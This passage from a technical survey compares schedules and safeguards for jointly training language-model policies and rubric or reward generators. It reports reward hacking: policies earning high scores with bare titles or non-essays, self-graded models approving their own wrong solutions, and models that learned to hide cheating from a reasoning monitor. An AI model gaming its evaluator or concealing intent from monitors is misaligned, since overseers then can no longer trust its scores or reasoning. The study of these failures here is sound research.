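$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[p(r)(1-p(r))\,\|u_r\|^2\big]+\operatorname{Var}_r\big(p(r)\,u_r\big)$$

The term with $p(1-p)$ appears in both and reflects luck in the judge's verdict, since a judge can err under a good rubric and guess correctly under a bad one. The generator has an extra term because it tries many rubrics, and each moves the weights in a different direction.

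The extra term doesn't settle the comparison, because $u_r$ might be much shorter than $u_j$. Xu and colleagues therefore assume that

$$\frac{\|u_r\|}{\|u_j\|}>\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{1-p+C\,p}}$$

where $C$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the rubrics' pulls differ. If the judge is right 70% of the time and $C$ is 0.5, the generator's vector has to be at least 0.68 times as long as the judge's. Under this assumption, the generator's gradient is always the noisier one. Xu and colleagues defend it by noting that the two models write texts of comparable length in the same vocabulary. Their own settings allow the judge 1,024 tokens and the generator 512, so the margin may be thin.

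The calculation also only roughly matches the actual training. It leaves out the group average that GRPO subtracts, so if the judge were right under every rubric, the formula would give the generator a very noisy gradient, while under GRPO every advantage would be zero. It also treats differences between rubrics as a source of noise only in the generator's gradient. The judge's gradient depends on the rubric too, and storing one rubric per pair turns that noise into a fixed error.

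A larger gap is that the theorem doesn't justify the schedule. It compares the judge's phase with the generator's phase, but it doesn't compare alternating with simultaneous training, or starting with the judge with starting with the generator. A separate argument for starting with the judge is more convincing. If training raises the judge's accuracy from 60% to 80%, $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.24 to 0.16, and the generator learns from less random verdicts.

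Xu and colleagues tested whether to train the judge or the generator first. Training the judge first gave an average accuracy of 74.8% over ten tests of evaluators, compared with 72.4% for training the generator first. Most of that gap comes from one test of precise instruction-following, where accuracy was 41.9% with the judge first and 24.4% with the generator first. Across the other nine tests, the average difference is only 0.8 points. The large drop also looks unstable, because taking a majority vote of five judgments raised the generator-first accuracy on that test to 39.4%. With three cycles, swapping the order also changes which model trains last, so the experiment can't show whether it matters more which model trains first or which trains last.

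*RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a related system by several of the same researchers, comes with a convergence proof. The proof shows that within one phase, while the other model is frozen, GRPO approaches a point where the gradient of its own training objective is close to zero. For the true objective, it only gets near such a point, and the remaining error depends partly on the group size. The proof covers a single phase, so it doesn't show that alternating between the two models converges. In the $xy$ game, each player improves its own result on every turn, but the pair never reaches the equilibrium.

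### Updating at every step or in fixed phases

EvoRubrics updates its policy adapter and its rubric adapter at every training step, so neither trains for long against an outdated version of the other. But if both updates use the same grid of scores, each is still based on the other adapter as it was before the step. Separate adapters make this schedule possible. In a system that uses one set of weights for both roles, such as EvoLM, the two updates would have to be combined or take turns.

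EvoLM uses phases of fixed length, and Li and colleagues tried five lengths. Each run trains the policy for 500 steps in total, so the phase length changes only how many phases those steps are divided into. The policy average covers twelve benchmarks, and the last column gives the trained rubrics' accuracy on RewardBench 2.

| Steps per phase | Policy phases | Policy average | Rubric accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
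| 2 | 250 | 67.9 | 46.4 |
| 10 | 50 | 68.5 | 44.5 |
| 20 | 25 | 68.6 | 46.9 |
| 50 | 10 | 69.3 | 46.0 |
| 100 | 5 | 68.7 | 48.5 |

Li and colleagues explain the peak at 50 as a compromise. In very short phases, neither the policy nor the generator learns much before the other changes. In very long ones, the generator keeps training on the output of an unchanged policy, so its rubrics fit the next phase less well. The $xy$ game has the same problem with long turns. The rubric accuracies fit this account only loosely, since the longest phases produced the most accurate rubrics but only the second-best policy.

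The differences are small, though, and depend heavily on one benchmark. Going from 2 steps to 50 raised the average by 1.4 points, and about half of that came from the coding test HumanEval+, where the score rose from 77.9% to 86.2%. The same test is erratic in Li and colleagues' other experiments. When they changed only the judge's size, its score ranged from 72.3% to 86.2% with no consistent trend. The steady rise from 2 to 50 steps is mild evidence against very short phases. The drop of 0.6 points from 50 to 100 is too small to be much evidence either way. Training the generator to completion and then freezing it, which amounts to a single switch, gave 68.0% or 68.3% depending on the preference pairs, well within the range of the alternating runs.

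### Switching when the scores call for it

A fixed schedule can't respond to how training is going, so it may keep training the policy on saturated rubrics or keep revising rubrics that still separate the answers well. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* introduces RACE, a method that uses the scores to decide when to switch between updating the policy and updating the rubric. RACE uses the same models and batch sizes as EvoLM.

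**Sorting the groups.** After the judge has scored a group of eight answers, RACE checks whether the scores differ enough to learn from. A group fails if the standard deviation is at most 0.03 or if at least 70% of the pairs of answers are tied. RACE uses the groups that pass to update the policy in the usual way. If a group fails, RACE compares the wording and meaning of its answers. If they are nearly the same in both, it drops the group. If they differ, the rubric has failed to distinguish them, so RACE saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a pair in a pool for training the generator, which holds up to 2,048 pairs.

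The tie rule also removes some groups that aren't saturated. Suppose seven answers about a kitchen burn score 0.9 and one that recommends butter scores 0.7. Of the 28 pairs, 21 (75%) are tied, so the rule removes the group even though the rubric scored the bad answer lower, and the policy learns nothing from the difference. But the rule also prevents the oversized updates that GRPO makes when one answer differs on a trivial point.

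The check on wording may rarely flag answers as too similar. It divides the number of distinct three-word sequences in the group by the total number, and the listed threshold is 0.05. Eight identical copies of an answer that doesn't repeat itself would score 1/8, or 0.125, which is above the threshold. If RACE used the listed value, it would treat the rubric as at fault even for a group of exact copies, and would save two identical answers as a training pair, though no rubric can separate them.

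**The saturation trigger.** RACE counts a group as saturated if its average score is high and its standard deviation is at most 0.06. It then keeps a running average of the saturated share $f_t$:

$$\hat f_t=a f_t+(1-a)\hat f_{t-1}$$

where $a$ sets how much weight the latest batch gets. When the running average reaches 0.40, the policy phase ends. The average restarts from zero in each policy phase, so a single bad batch can't end a phase immediately. If $a$ were 0.1 and 60% of the groups were saturated at every step, the switch would come after 11 steps.

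In the rubric phase, RACE rewards the generator based on the margin, as EvoLM does, but uses the saved pairs. It returns to training the policy when this reward plateaus, meaning that the average over the last five steps exceeds the average over the previous five by 0.005 or less. The comparison needs ten steps of data, so a rubric phase lasts at least ten steps.

**Threshold control.** RACE adjusts its thresholds during training because the right values may change as the policy improves. The target is to set aside 20% of the groups. If the running share is 30%, the relative error is (0.30 − 0.20) / 0.20 = 0.5, and the threshold for the standard deviation falls by 0.003 times that error, from 0.03 to 0.0285, so fewer groups fail the check. Similar rules steer the phases toward target lengths. If recent policy phases have averaged more than 25 steps, RACE lowers the saturation threshold so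 that the next switch comes sooner. If rubric phases have averaged more than 12 steps, it counts a larger improvement as a plateau.

These targets make RACE switch phases on a more regular schedule than its triggers suggest. Rubric phases have a minimum of 10 steps and a target of 12, and in training they stayed close to the target. Policy phases varied more, averaging 27.0 steps in the first half of training and 21.4 in the second. This is consistent with a stronger policy saturating its rubrics sooner, but the controller pushed phase lengths toward 25 steps throughout, so they are only a rough measure of how fast saturation occurred.

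### How much the timing matters

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* reports results for its method with parts removed or settings changed. The policy average here covers eight benchmarks, so it isn't comparable with the twelve-benchmark averages for EvoLM's phase lengths. Rubric accuracy is again measured on RewardBench 2, and the paper gives it only for the versions with parts removed.

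| Version | Policy average | Rubric accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full RACE | 73.0 | 49.2 |
| Thresholds stay at their starting values | 72.1 | 47.1 |
| Phases of random length | 71.4 | 45.3 |
| Fixed phases of 50 steps | 71.3 | 44.3 |
| Generator trains on randomly chosen pairs | 71.4 | 47.9 |
| Policy trains on all groups | 70.8 | 48.7 |
| Target lengths of 10 and 5 steps | 71.4 | – |
| Target of setting aside 10% of groups | 71.4 | – |

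Replacing the triggers with fixed phases lowers the policy's score by 1.7 points, and random phases lower it by 1.6. The rubrics' scores fall more, by 4.9 and 3.9 points respectively. This supports the claim that a generator learns more when it trains at the right moments, though the policy benefits much less.

Choosing which groups to learn from matters at least as much as choosing when to switch. With all the triggers in place, training the policy on every group lowered the score by 2.2 points. Groups with identical scores provide no learning signal, so the drop probably comes from groups with tiny differences, which GRPO magnifies. A version that filtered out only collapsed groups and had no pool of saved pairs reached only 70.9.

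The comparison with fixed phases also changes more than the timing. RACE made about 500 policy updates and 200 rubric updates, while phases of 50 steps divide training equally between the two roles. RACE also switched about twice as often as a 50-step policy phase would allow. The ablation has no run with fixed phases of 25 and 12 steps, which would have isolated the value of the triggers. The version with targets of 10 and 5 steps kept the triggers but did no better than random phases, which suggests that the typical phase length matters a good deal.

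Nearly every change, including lowering the target share of groups to set aside from 20% to 10%, reduces the average to about 71. Either the method needs careful tuning or the full version scored well by chance. In the 10% version, about two-thirds of the loss comes from one reasoning benchmark, BBH, where the score fell from 72.3% to 63.8%. The scores for RACE come from three runs, but the paper doesn't include their spread. Better timing plausibly adds one or two points, but these results can't show how much of that gain requires triggers rather than a well-chosen timer.

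The saving in computation is easier to establish. A policy step takes 512 judge evaluations, one for each answer. A rubric step takes 1,024, because the judge scores two answers with each of the 512 candidate rubrics. With 500 policy steps and 200 rubric steps, RACE needs about 461,000 evaluations. Equal phases would need 768,000, for 500 steps of each kind, so RACE uses 40% fewer evaluations for the same number of policy steps.

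## Feedback loops: how scores can rise while answers do not improve

Switching phases at the right moment keeps the scores spread out, but wrong answers can still score higher than right ones. A policy that trains long enough against a fixed evaluator tends to exploit the evaluator's flaws, which is the main argument for updating the evaluator. Updating it creates new problems, because the material for the update often comes from the same models the evaluator grades.

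### What happens when the reward model stays fixed

To measure how far a reward model can mislead a policy, researchers need to know the true quality of every answer throughout training, and collecting those judgments from people would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of people. They used it to label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then trained the policy against one of the smaller models and used the gold model to measure the quality of the policy's answers.

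The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. With reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data it learned from. The peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and the whole gain is gone at $e$ times that distance. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, for example, the gain peaks at 1.36 when the divergence is 7.4 and falls back to zero at 54.6. Beyond that, the policy is worse than before training. Someone watching only the smaller model's score would see no sign of the peak.

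*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the range where the true reward falls as the trained reward rises, which here is everything past the peak. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that larger reward models and more training data reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. Overoptimization can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs.

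### Retraining the reward model

The usual remedy is to label some of the policy's newer answers and retrain the reward model on them. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled each pair of answers, and they trained a new reward model on the labels.

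Overoptimization shrank over the rounds, but some remained after the fourth in every variant, and most variants improved little after the third. Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization, while restarting from the original policy was more reliable. The models were tiny by current standards (the policy had 410 million parameters), so the number of useful rounds may differ for larger ones. The conditions were still fairly favorable for a changing evaluator, because a gold model supplied correct labels in every round. EvoLM has no such source of labels and never restarts its policy.

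*Cooper* (Hong, Yan et al., 2025) updates the reward model at every training step instead of in rounds. The tasks are math problems with known answers. The reward model has 1.5 billion parameters and reads the problem, the reference answer and the policy's solution. A separate rule-based checker extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference. In a test on 1,098 solutions, the checker accepted 360, of which 345 (96%) were correct. However, it accepted only 63% of all the correct solutions because it couldn't parse unusual formats.

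Cooper uses the checker only where it is reliable. At each step, the policy writes 16 solutions to each problem, and the reward model's scores determine the policy update. The trainer then picks a solution that the checker accepts and has an assistant model rewrite it so that it ends in a wrong answer. If the checker rejects the rewrite, the original and the rewrite form a preference pair, and the reward model learns to score the original higher.

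The table gives average accuracy on five math benchmarks for two small policies.

| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9 | 38.5 |
| Checker only | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Cooper | 58.0 | 42.7 |

(Hong and colleagues print 38.91 for the Qwen policy with the fixed reward model, but the five scores they list average 29.2.)

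With the fixed reward model, the training reward jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120, just as accuracy on one benchmark began to collapse. Cooper's reward stayed near 0.5, and its accuracy kept improving. On the usual measure, a fixed test of verification, the reward model scored 89.4% before training and about 89.7% during Cooper's training. This test used stored solutions, so it did not distinguish a reward model that the policy could exploit from one that it couldn't. *EvoRS* (2026) argues more generally that reward models need testing on the answers the policy writes during training.

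The design of the pairs suggests why the updates worked. The rewrite keeps most of the original solution, so any phrase that had been raising scores undeservedly probably appears in both versions. The reward model can't use that phrase to tell them apart, but it can use the wrong final answer. Making a pair requires at least one accepted solution, however, so Cooper can correct an exploit on a problem only while the policy still solves that problem some of the time.

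It also beat the checker alone by only about half a point. Using a learned reward model introduced the risk of collapse, and updating the model removed that risk. The experiment is good evidence that updates can prevent hacking when a reliable rule chooses the training data. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) takes a similar precaution by retraining its reward model only on examples that agree with the final outcome. Most tasks that call for rubrics have no reliable rule for choosing training data.

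### A rubric that gets easier

Without a rule, a system needs some other way to decide whether a change to the evaluator is an improvement. The policy's average score is a tempting choice, since training produces it anyway. But, as *DecoEvo* points out, that score can rise either because the answers improve or because the rubrics become easier. If $J(s,g)$ is the average score of policy $s$ under rubric generator $g$, and both change, then

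$$J(s',g')-J(s,g)=\big[J(s',g')-J(s,g')\big]+\big[J(s,g')-J(s,g)\big]$$

The first bracket compares two policies under the same generator. The second compares two generators on the same policy, so it can be large even if no answer changes.

In the burn example, the four answers averaged 0.6. Only answer C explained when to see a doctor, which was worth 0.2. If the generator replaces that criterion with "discusses burns", all four answers pass it, and the average rises to 0.75. Answers B and C now tie at 0.9, and the rubric no longer rewards the policy for explaining when to see a doctor. A system that accepts whichever rubric gives the higher average would make this change.

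DecoEvo tests how much damage this does. It edits two documents, one with advice on answering and one with advice on writing rubrics. The same frozen model answers, writes rubrics, grades and proposes edits. Two audits decide whether to accept an edit to the rubric advice:

- In the structural audit, the model reads a question and its rubric, without any answers, and rates how well the rubric covers what the task requires.
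- In the contrastive audit, it compares two answers that the rubric scored almost equally. It chooses the better one before seeing the rubric, then explains what the rubric missed.

DecoEvo accepts an edit if it clearly improves one audit on held-out questions without making the other noticeably worse. The comparison version uses the same starting documents, audits, proposed edits and schedule, but accepts edits to the rubric advice based on the answering model's average score. A third version never changes the rubric advice. The table shows averages over five benchmarks, graded with the benchmarks' own rubrics or checklists, which no version saw during optimization.

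| Version | GPT-4o | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 61.2 | 59.1 | 62.0 |
| Fixed rubric advice | 61.7 | 60.4 | 63.2 |
| Edits chosen by score | 60.2 | 59.6 | 62.2 |
| Edits chosen by audits | 64.8 | 62.1 | 65.0 |

Choosing edits to the rubric advice by score was worse than leaving the advice alone in 13 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and worse than no optimization in seven. For the two Qwen models, it mostly canceled the benefit of better answering advice. For GPT-4o, it left the average one point below the starting level. On a held-out set of medical questions, the official score peaked and then declined, while the internal score was still high at the end, at 89.1.

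Choosing edits by score also moved the rubrics away from the official ones. On the medical questions, 54.2% of the criteria written with fixed advice matched an official criterion, compared with 47.5% when edits were chosen by score and 63.7% when they were chosen by audit. The share of official criteria that the rubrics covered changed in the same direction, so the score-driven rubrics contained more irrelevant criteria and also missed more relevant ones. This doesn't quite prove that the rubrics became easier to satisfy. A direct test would grade the same answers under early and late rubrics, as was done in the meta-rewarding experiments, where the judge became more generous.

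Better rubrics explain only part of DecoEvo's advantage. When the audit findings went straight to the answering advice and the rubric advice stayed fixed, GPT-4o still gained 2.0 points on HealthBench, compared with 3.6 for the full method. Checking edits on held-out questions mattered more than any other single component, and skipping that check lowered scores by 2.4 to 2.9 points. This fits a warning in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) that a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of later answers, since a bad line in the rubric advice can make the rubric worse for every question.

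Few systems that train a generator's weights make this mistake so directly. EvoLM and RACE reward the gap between two answers' scores, which an easy criterion doesn't widen. EvoRubrics without its reference rubrics comes closest, since its generator is rewarded when revised answers score higher under its own rubric. Rewarding a gap removes the need to judge whether scores are too generous, but a person or some other source still has to determine which answer should score higher.

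### Labels from inside the loop

In EvoLM's main runs, the rubric phase pairs new answers with old ones and marks the new ones as better. Suppose the small judge is slightly more likely to pass a long answer, perhaps because a long answer is more likely to contain something resembling each criterion. During the policy phase, answers about burns grow from 300 to 320 words without giving better advice, but the rubric phase still marks them as better. A criterion like "discusses several treatments in detail" then earns a reward because it favors the new answer, while "gives the essential steps briefly" gets a negative margin because it favors the old one. The next policy phase begins with rubrics that reward detail, so answers grow faster and the next set of pairs differs even more in length.

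A simple model with invented numbers shows how this compounds. The rubrics start with a weight of 0.02 on criteria that favor length. Each policy phase lengthens the answers by 1,000 words times the current weight, and each rubric phase raises the weight by 0.0005 for every word the answers have gained.

| Cycle | Words added | Answer length | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 300 | 0.020 |
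| 1 | 20 | 320 | 0.030 |
| 2 | 30 | 350 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 45 | 395 | 0.068 |
| 4 | 68 | 463 | 0.101 |
| 5 | 101 | 564 | 0.152 |

The rubrics' weight on length grows by half in every cycle. If it had started at −0.02, the answers would have become shorter at the same accelerating pace, so the loop amplifies whatever small bias it starts with. A human labeler who found 300 words about right would start preferring the older answers, and the weight would fall, but nothing in EvoLM lowers it. If answers reach a length limit, newer and older ones no longer differ in length, so the weight stops growing but stays at its current level.

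In actual training, the weights in a rubric have to add up to about 1, and newer answers also differ from older ones in ways that reflect real progress. If the policy is improving quickly, correctness probably distinguishes newer answers from older ones better than length does. The risk is greater once progress slows, because the labels still favor the newer answer. In the rerun of EvoLM in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, the average on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8% at step 500 to 61.0% at step 1,000. If the rerun used the same kind of pairs, the generator spent the second half of training learning to prefer answers that were hardly better, at least on those tests.

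Li and colleagues also varied the interval between the older and newer answers. If newer answers really are better, a longer interval should make the labels more reliable. The policy averaged 68.6% with intervals of 5 to 20 steps, 69.3% with 20 to 100 and 68.9% with 100 to 300. These differences are too small to show that more reliable labels helped, or that wrong labels did much harm. The figures also don't show whether a preference for length or some other surface feature grew during training.

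In the pairs that RACE saves from groups its rubric failed to separate, the higher-scoring answer counts as better. If RACE set a group aside because the standard deviation was at most 0.03, the gap between the best and worst of the eight answers can't be more than 0.12. A new rubric with margin $m$ on that pair then earns

$$\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{m}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

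where $m_{\text{old}}$ is the margin under the old rubric. Suppose a long answer scored 0.92 and a short one 0.90. A new rubric that puts the long answer ahead by 0.05 earns the full reward of 1. A new rubric that puts the short answer ahead by 0.05 earns −1, even if the short answer is better and the old rubric was wrong. RACE looks for rubrics that have failed and then uses their faint preferences as the correct ones.

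In about 24.5% of the groups in RACE's training, the old rubric gave all eight answers the same score. When this happens, a tie-breaking rule decides which answer counts as better. RACE aims to set aside 20% of groups, fewer than the number with identical scores, so many of the saved pairs were probably in arbitrary order. These pairs should do less harm than the near-ties, which repeat the old rubric's bias in a consistent direction. Arbitrary labels mostly add noise because they favor long answers about as often as short ones.

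RACE's rubrics still ranked answers a little better than EvoLM's on RewardBench 2, both with the small training judge and with GPT-5.4 as the judge (65.7% against 63.4%), so self-labeling didn't ruin them. Training to separate answers probably helps in itself, as it did for DynamicRubric's generator, and many of the old rubrics' slight preferences may have been correct.

### When the policy and the rubric share the same mistakes

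Using two models helps catch errors only if the models make different ones. If a policy and a rubric generator each get 10% of questions wrong independently, both get the same question wrong 1% of the time. If they share one set of weights, that could rise to 10%. A policy that recommends butter for burns would then train on rubrics that reward this advice, and more training on that question would make the policy recommend butter more consistently.

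Researchers have warned about this but have hardly measured it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) observed that if the same signal guides training and evaluation, their failures will be correlated. *DecoEvo*, in which one model fills every role, calls for experiments that give the roles to different models.

In EvoLM, one shared model tied with two separate ones, but this comparison can't show what a generator with different misconceptions would have contributed. Both separate models started as Qwen3-8B, so they began with the same misconceptions, and training on each other's output gave them little chance to lose them.

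*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the nearest measurement, from an experiment in which a model solved reasoning problems and then answered questions about its own solutions, and those answers determined its reward. Accuracy rose and leveled off, but when training continued far beyond that point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept climbing, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that it would also approve. Including the true answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. The experiment shows that self-grading can fail badly, but not that shared weights caused the failure, because the policy trained against Cooper's fixed reward model also collapsed, even though the two were separate models.

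*Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning* reports stable training and better results than self-rewarding methods. Several agents that share one policy propose, criticize and revise solutions, and a criticism earns a reward if it helps another agent improve. But training would likely also be stable if all the agents agreed on the same wrong answer, so stability is weak evidence against shared misconceptions.

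A proper test would take answers that experts have marked as wrong and compare how often they pass under rubrics from two equally accurate generators, one that shares the policy's weights and one from another model family. Lee and colleagues found that judges rarely overrode a wrong reference that matched their own answer, which suggests that rubrics from the generator sharing the policy's weights might pass more of the wrong answers.

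### When both sides adapt to the judge

When the rubric generator trains too, it usually gets its rewards from the same frozen judge as the policy. In a loop like EvoLM's, the generator then also learns from the judge's mistakes. In the earlier burn example, the judge gave an answer undeserved credit for the line "this also covers when to seek medical help". Newer answers contain this line and older ones don't, so the judge's mistake gives a criterion about medical help a positive margin. The generator then writes more criteria of that kind, and the policy has more occasions to use the line. Because the judge is frozen, its weaknesses stay the same throughout training, and both models can learn them.

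Training against a judge that reasons before giving its verdict doesn't necessarily produce a better policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained policies against judges that reasoned first and judges that gave their verdicts directly. A separate gold judge usually rated the policies trained against the direct judges higher. One hypothesis in the paper is that the reasoning judges had learned arguments that fit their training examples and became unreliable as the policy's answers changed. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

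### A second model that revises the grading prompt

Another approach is to use a second model to look for exploits. *Toward Evaluative Thinking* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, Meta Policy Optimization (MPO). The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, writes essays, and a much larger judge model grades them according to a written prompt. After every ten batches of 64 essays, a "meta" model reads a sample of the essays, their scores and the current grading prompt. It looks for scores that seem wrong, drafts a revised prompt for each sampled essay and merges the drafts into one. Only the policy's weights change.

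In one example, the instruction asked for an essay arguing that the US Drug Enforcement Agency does more harm than good. The policy generated only a statement that it was ready and a request for the instruction. The judge gave this 3 out of 5. The meta model identified the missing essay, recommended a score of 0, and proposed a ten-point scale on which an essay that is off topic or far too short gets 0. Under the old prompt, the policy would have kept scoring 3 out of 5 without writing an essay.

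Kim and colleagues compared MPO with several fixed grading prompts. They had GPT-4o choose the better of two essays in thousands of comparisons and converted the results to Elo ratings, in which a higher number means more wins.

| Grading prompt | 32B judge | 72B judge |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 794 | 889 |
| Basic prompt, fixed | 984 | 1111 |
| Expert prompt, fixed | 1084 | 706 |
| Prompt refined in advance with GPT-4o, then fixed | 970 | 1050 |
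| Basic prompt, revised by MPO | 1168 | 1244 |

The rating of 706 came from reward hacking. With the expert prompt and the larger judge, the policy learned to write only a title, such as "Robots and the Future of Humanity: A Dilemma of Progress and Responsibility", and the judge often gave it 4 or 5 out of 5. Two more runs failed in the same way, but all three used the same random seed, so they are weaker evidence than three independent failures. The same expert prompt worked well with the smaller judge. A careful rubric and a larger judge therefore don't guarantee protection against reward hacking, and it seems hard to predict which combinations will fail.

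MPO's revisions made grading stricter, contrary to what the burn example might suggest. When Kim and colleagues graded the same 1,000 essays with early and late prompts from one run, the late prompts gave lower scores. The meta model is not rewarded for raising the policy's score, so it has no incentive to relax the standard. The final essay prompt they print has nine criteria worth 125 points in total, up from 5 points at the start, so the rise in raw reward during training is little evidence of better essays.

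Policies trained with MPO still found exploits despite the extra layer. At times they wrote bare titles, essays in Chinese or very short answers, until later revisions of the prompt stopped them. The meta model therefore corrects exploits only after they appear in the essays it samples. If an exploit occurred in 1% of essays, a sample of 20 would have an 18% chance of including it. At 10%, the chance would be 88%, so rare exploits can spread for a while before the prompt changes.

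The meta model also has to recognize an exploit. A bare title is easy to spot. In two of the four setups, the judge and the meta model were the same model with different instructions, so spotting such exploits evidently depends on asking the right question as well as on ability. Ability still seems to matter, since replacing a 32B meta model with a 72B one raised the rating by 32 points with the smaller judge and 52 with the larger one. Making the judge larger raised it by 12 points with the smaller meta model and 32 with the larger one. Kim and colleagues write that the judge's size mattered more, but in their own ratings the meta model's size made the bigger difference. An essay with an invented statistic or a plausible but empty argument would be much harder to catch, and if both models accept it, no revision will remove it.

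Most of the useful changes to the essay prompt came in the first five to ten of 40 revisions. After that, either the policy had stopped finding new exploits or the meta model could not detect them. GPT-4o preferred the finished essays, which suggests that the policy had stopped finding exploits, at least those that produce obvious faults. However, GPT-4o is also a language model and may favor the same features as the models used in training.

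*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, predicts that repairs like these will redirect or hide some of the pressure on the evaluator. In experiments it describes, a monitor read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. Once the monitor's verdict counted toward the training reward, models learned to cheat without stating their intentions in the reasoning. MPO doesn't train its policy directly on the meta model's judgments, but every revised prompt brings some of their influence into the reward. Training can therefore remove the exploits that the meta model detects and leave the ones it misses.

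## The reference policy and the KL penalty

Kim and colleagues' meta model can only remove exploits that it detects. A KL penalty doesn't need to detect them, because it penalizes every move the policy makes away from a frozen copy of itself. EvoLM, RACE and EvoRubrics all include such a penalty, but they set it so low that it can do little to stop the policy from moving far from that copy when the rubric rewards it.

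### Where the penalty would stop training

The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the standard objective. For a single prompt, it is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

where $r(y)$ is the score of answer $y$. To find the best policy, define a new distribution that multiplies each answer's reference probability by an exponential of its score:

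$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$, and substituting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the optimum is $\pi^*$.

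Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to write either of two answers about a burn, and the rubric gives one 0.7 and the other 0.6. At the optimum, the odds favoring the higher-scoring answer are $e^{0.1/\beta}$. These odds depend strongly on $\beta$, and the values in use differ by a factor of 1,000. At the high end, *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses 0.1 for a GRPO baseline with an ordinary rubric reward. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.01 for a method called OnlineRubrics.

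| $\beta$ | Used in | Odds for a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | The privileged-information baseline | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.04 | DeepSeekMath | 12 to 1 |
| 0.01 | OnlineRubrics | 22,000 to 1 |
| 0.001 | EvoLM and RACE | $e^{100}$ to 1 |
| 0.0001 | EvoRubrics | $e^{1000}$ to 1 |

If the policy always writes the better-scoring answer, its average score rises by 0.05 and the divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.069, which is more than the gain, so the policy shifts only partway toward that answer. With $\beta$ at 0.001, the penalty is 0.0007, much less than the gain.

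Real answers have hundreds of tokens, so their divergences are much larger. *Rubrics as Privileged Information* studies a method in which a copy of the model that sees the rubric teaches a copy that doesn't. The paper measured how much seeing the rubric changes the untrained model's predictions. On science questions, the divergence averaged 0.33 per token over the middle of each answer, which at that rate is roughly 100 for a 300-token answer. If a policy learned to write as if it could see the rubric, its KL penalty would be about 10 points at $\beta=0.1$, ten times the full range of a rubric score, but only 0.1 at $\beta=0.001$.

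### What holds the policy back in practice

No run gets anywhere near odds of $e^{100}$, so something else must stop the policy first. Clipping probably isn't what stops it, because clipping compares the updated policy with the one that wrote the answers, which is at most a few steps old. This limits how fast the policy changes, but not how far it can move in total. EvoLM's clip range is 20% per update, and fifty such updates could still multiply a token's probability by 9,100. RACE also takes only one gradient step per batch, so the two policies that clipping compares are already nearly the same.

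The learning rate and the number of steps matter more. In EvoLM, each step changes a weight by at most roughly the learning rate, which is one millionth. After 500 policy steps and 500 rubric steps, no weight can have moved by much more than 0.001. Billions of small changes in the same direction can still alter the answers a great deal, but the run ends long before the policy reaches the optimum in the formula. EvoRubrics uses a learning rate 20 times higher for the policy, but it trains only small adapters, for a single pass through the data.

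These loops stay near their starting point mostly because people stop them early. That is a good safeguard for a short experiment, but it offers no protection in a run ten times as long, and longer runs are presumably the reason to use an evaluator that keeps up with the policy.

Even with unlimited steps, the formula also only roughly describes what GRPO does, because GRPO divides the scores by their standard deviation before weighing them against the penalty. Dividing by 0.068, the average standard deviation in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, has about the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by 0.068. The penalty is therefore weakest, relative to the reward, when the scores are closest together and the differences between them are least reliable.

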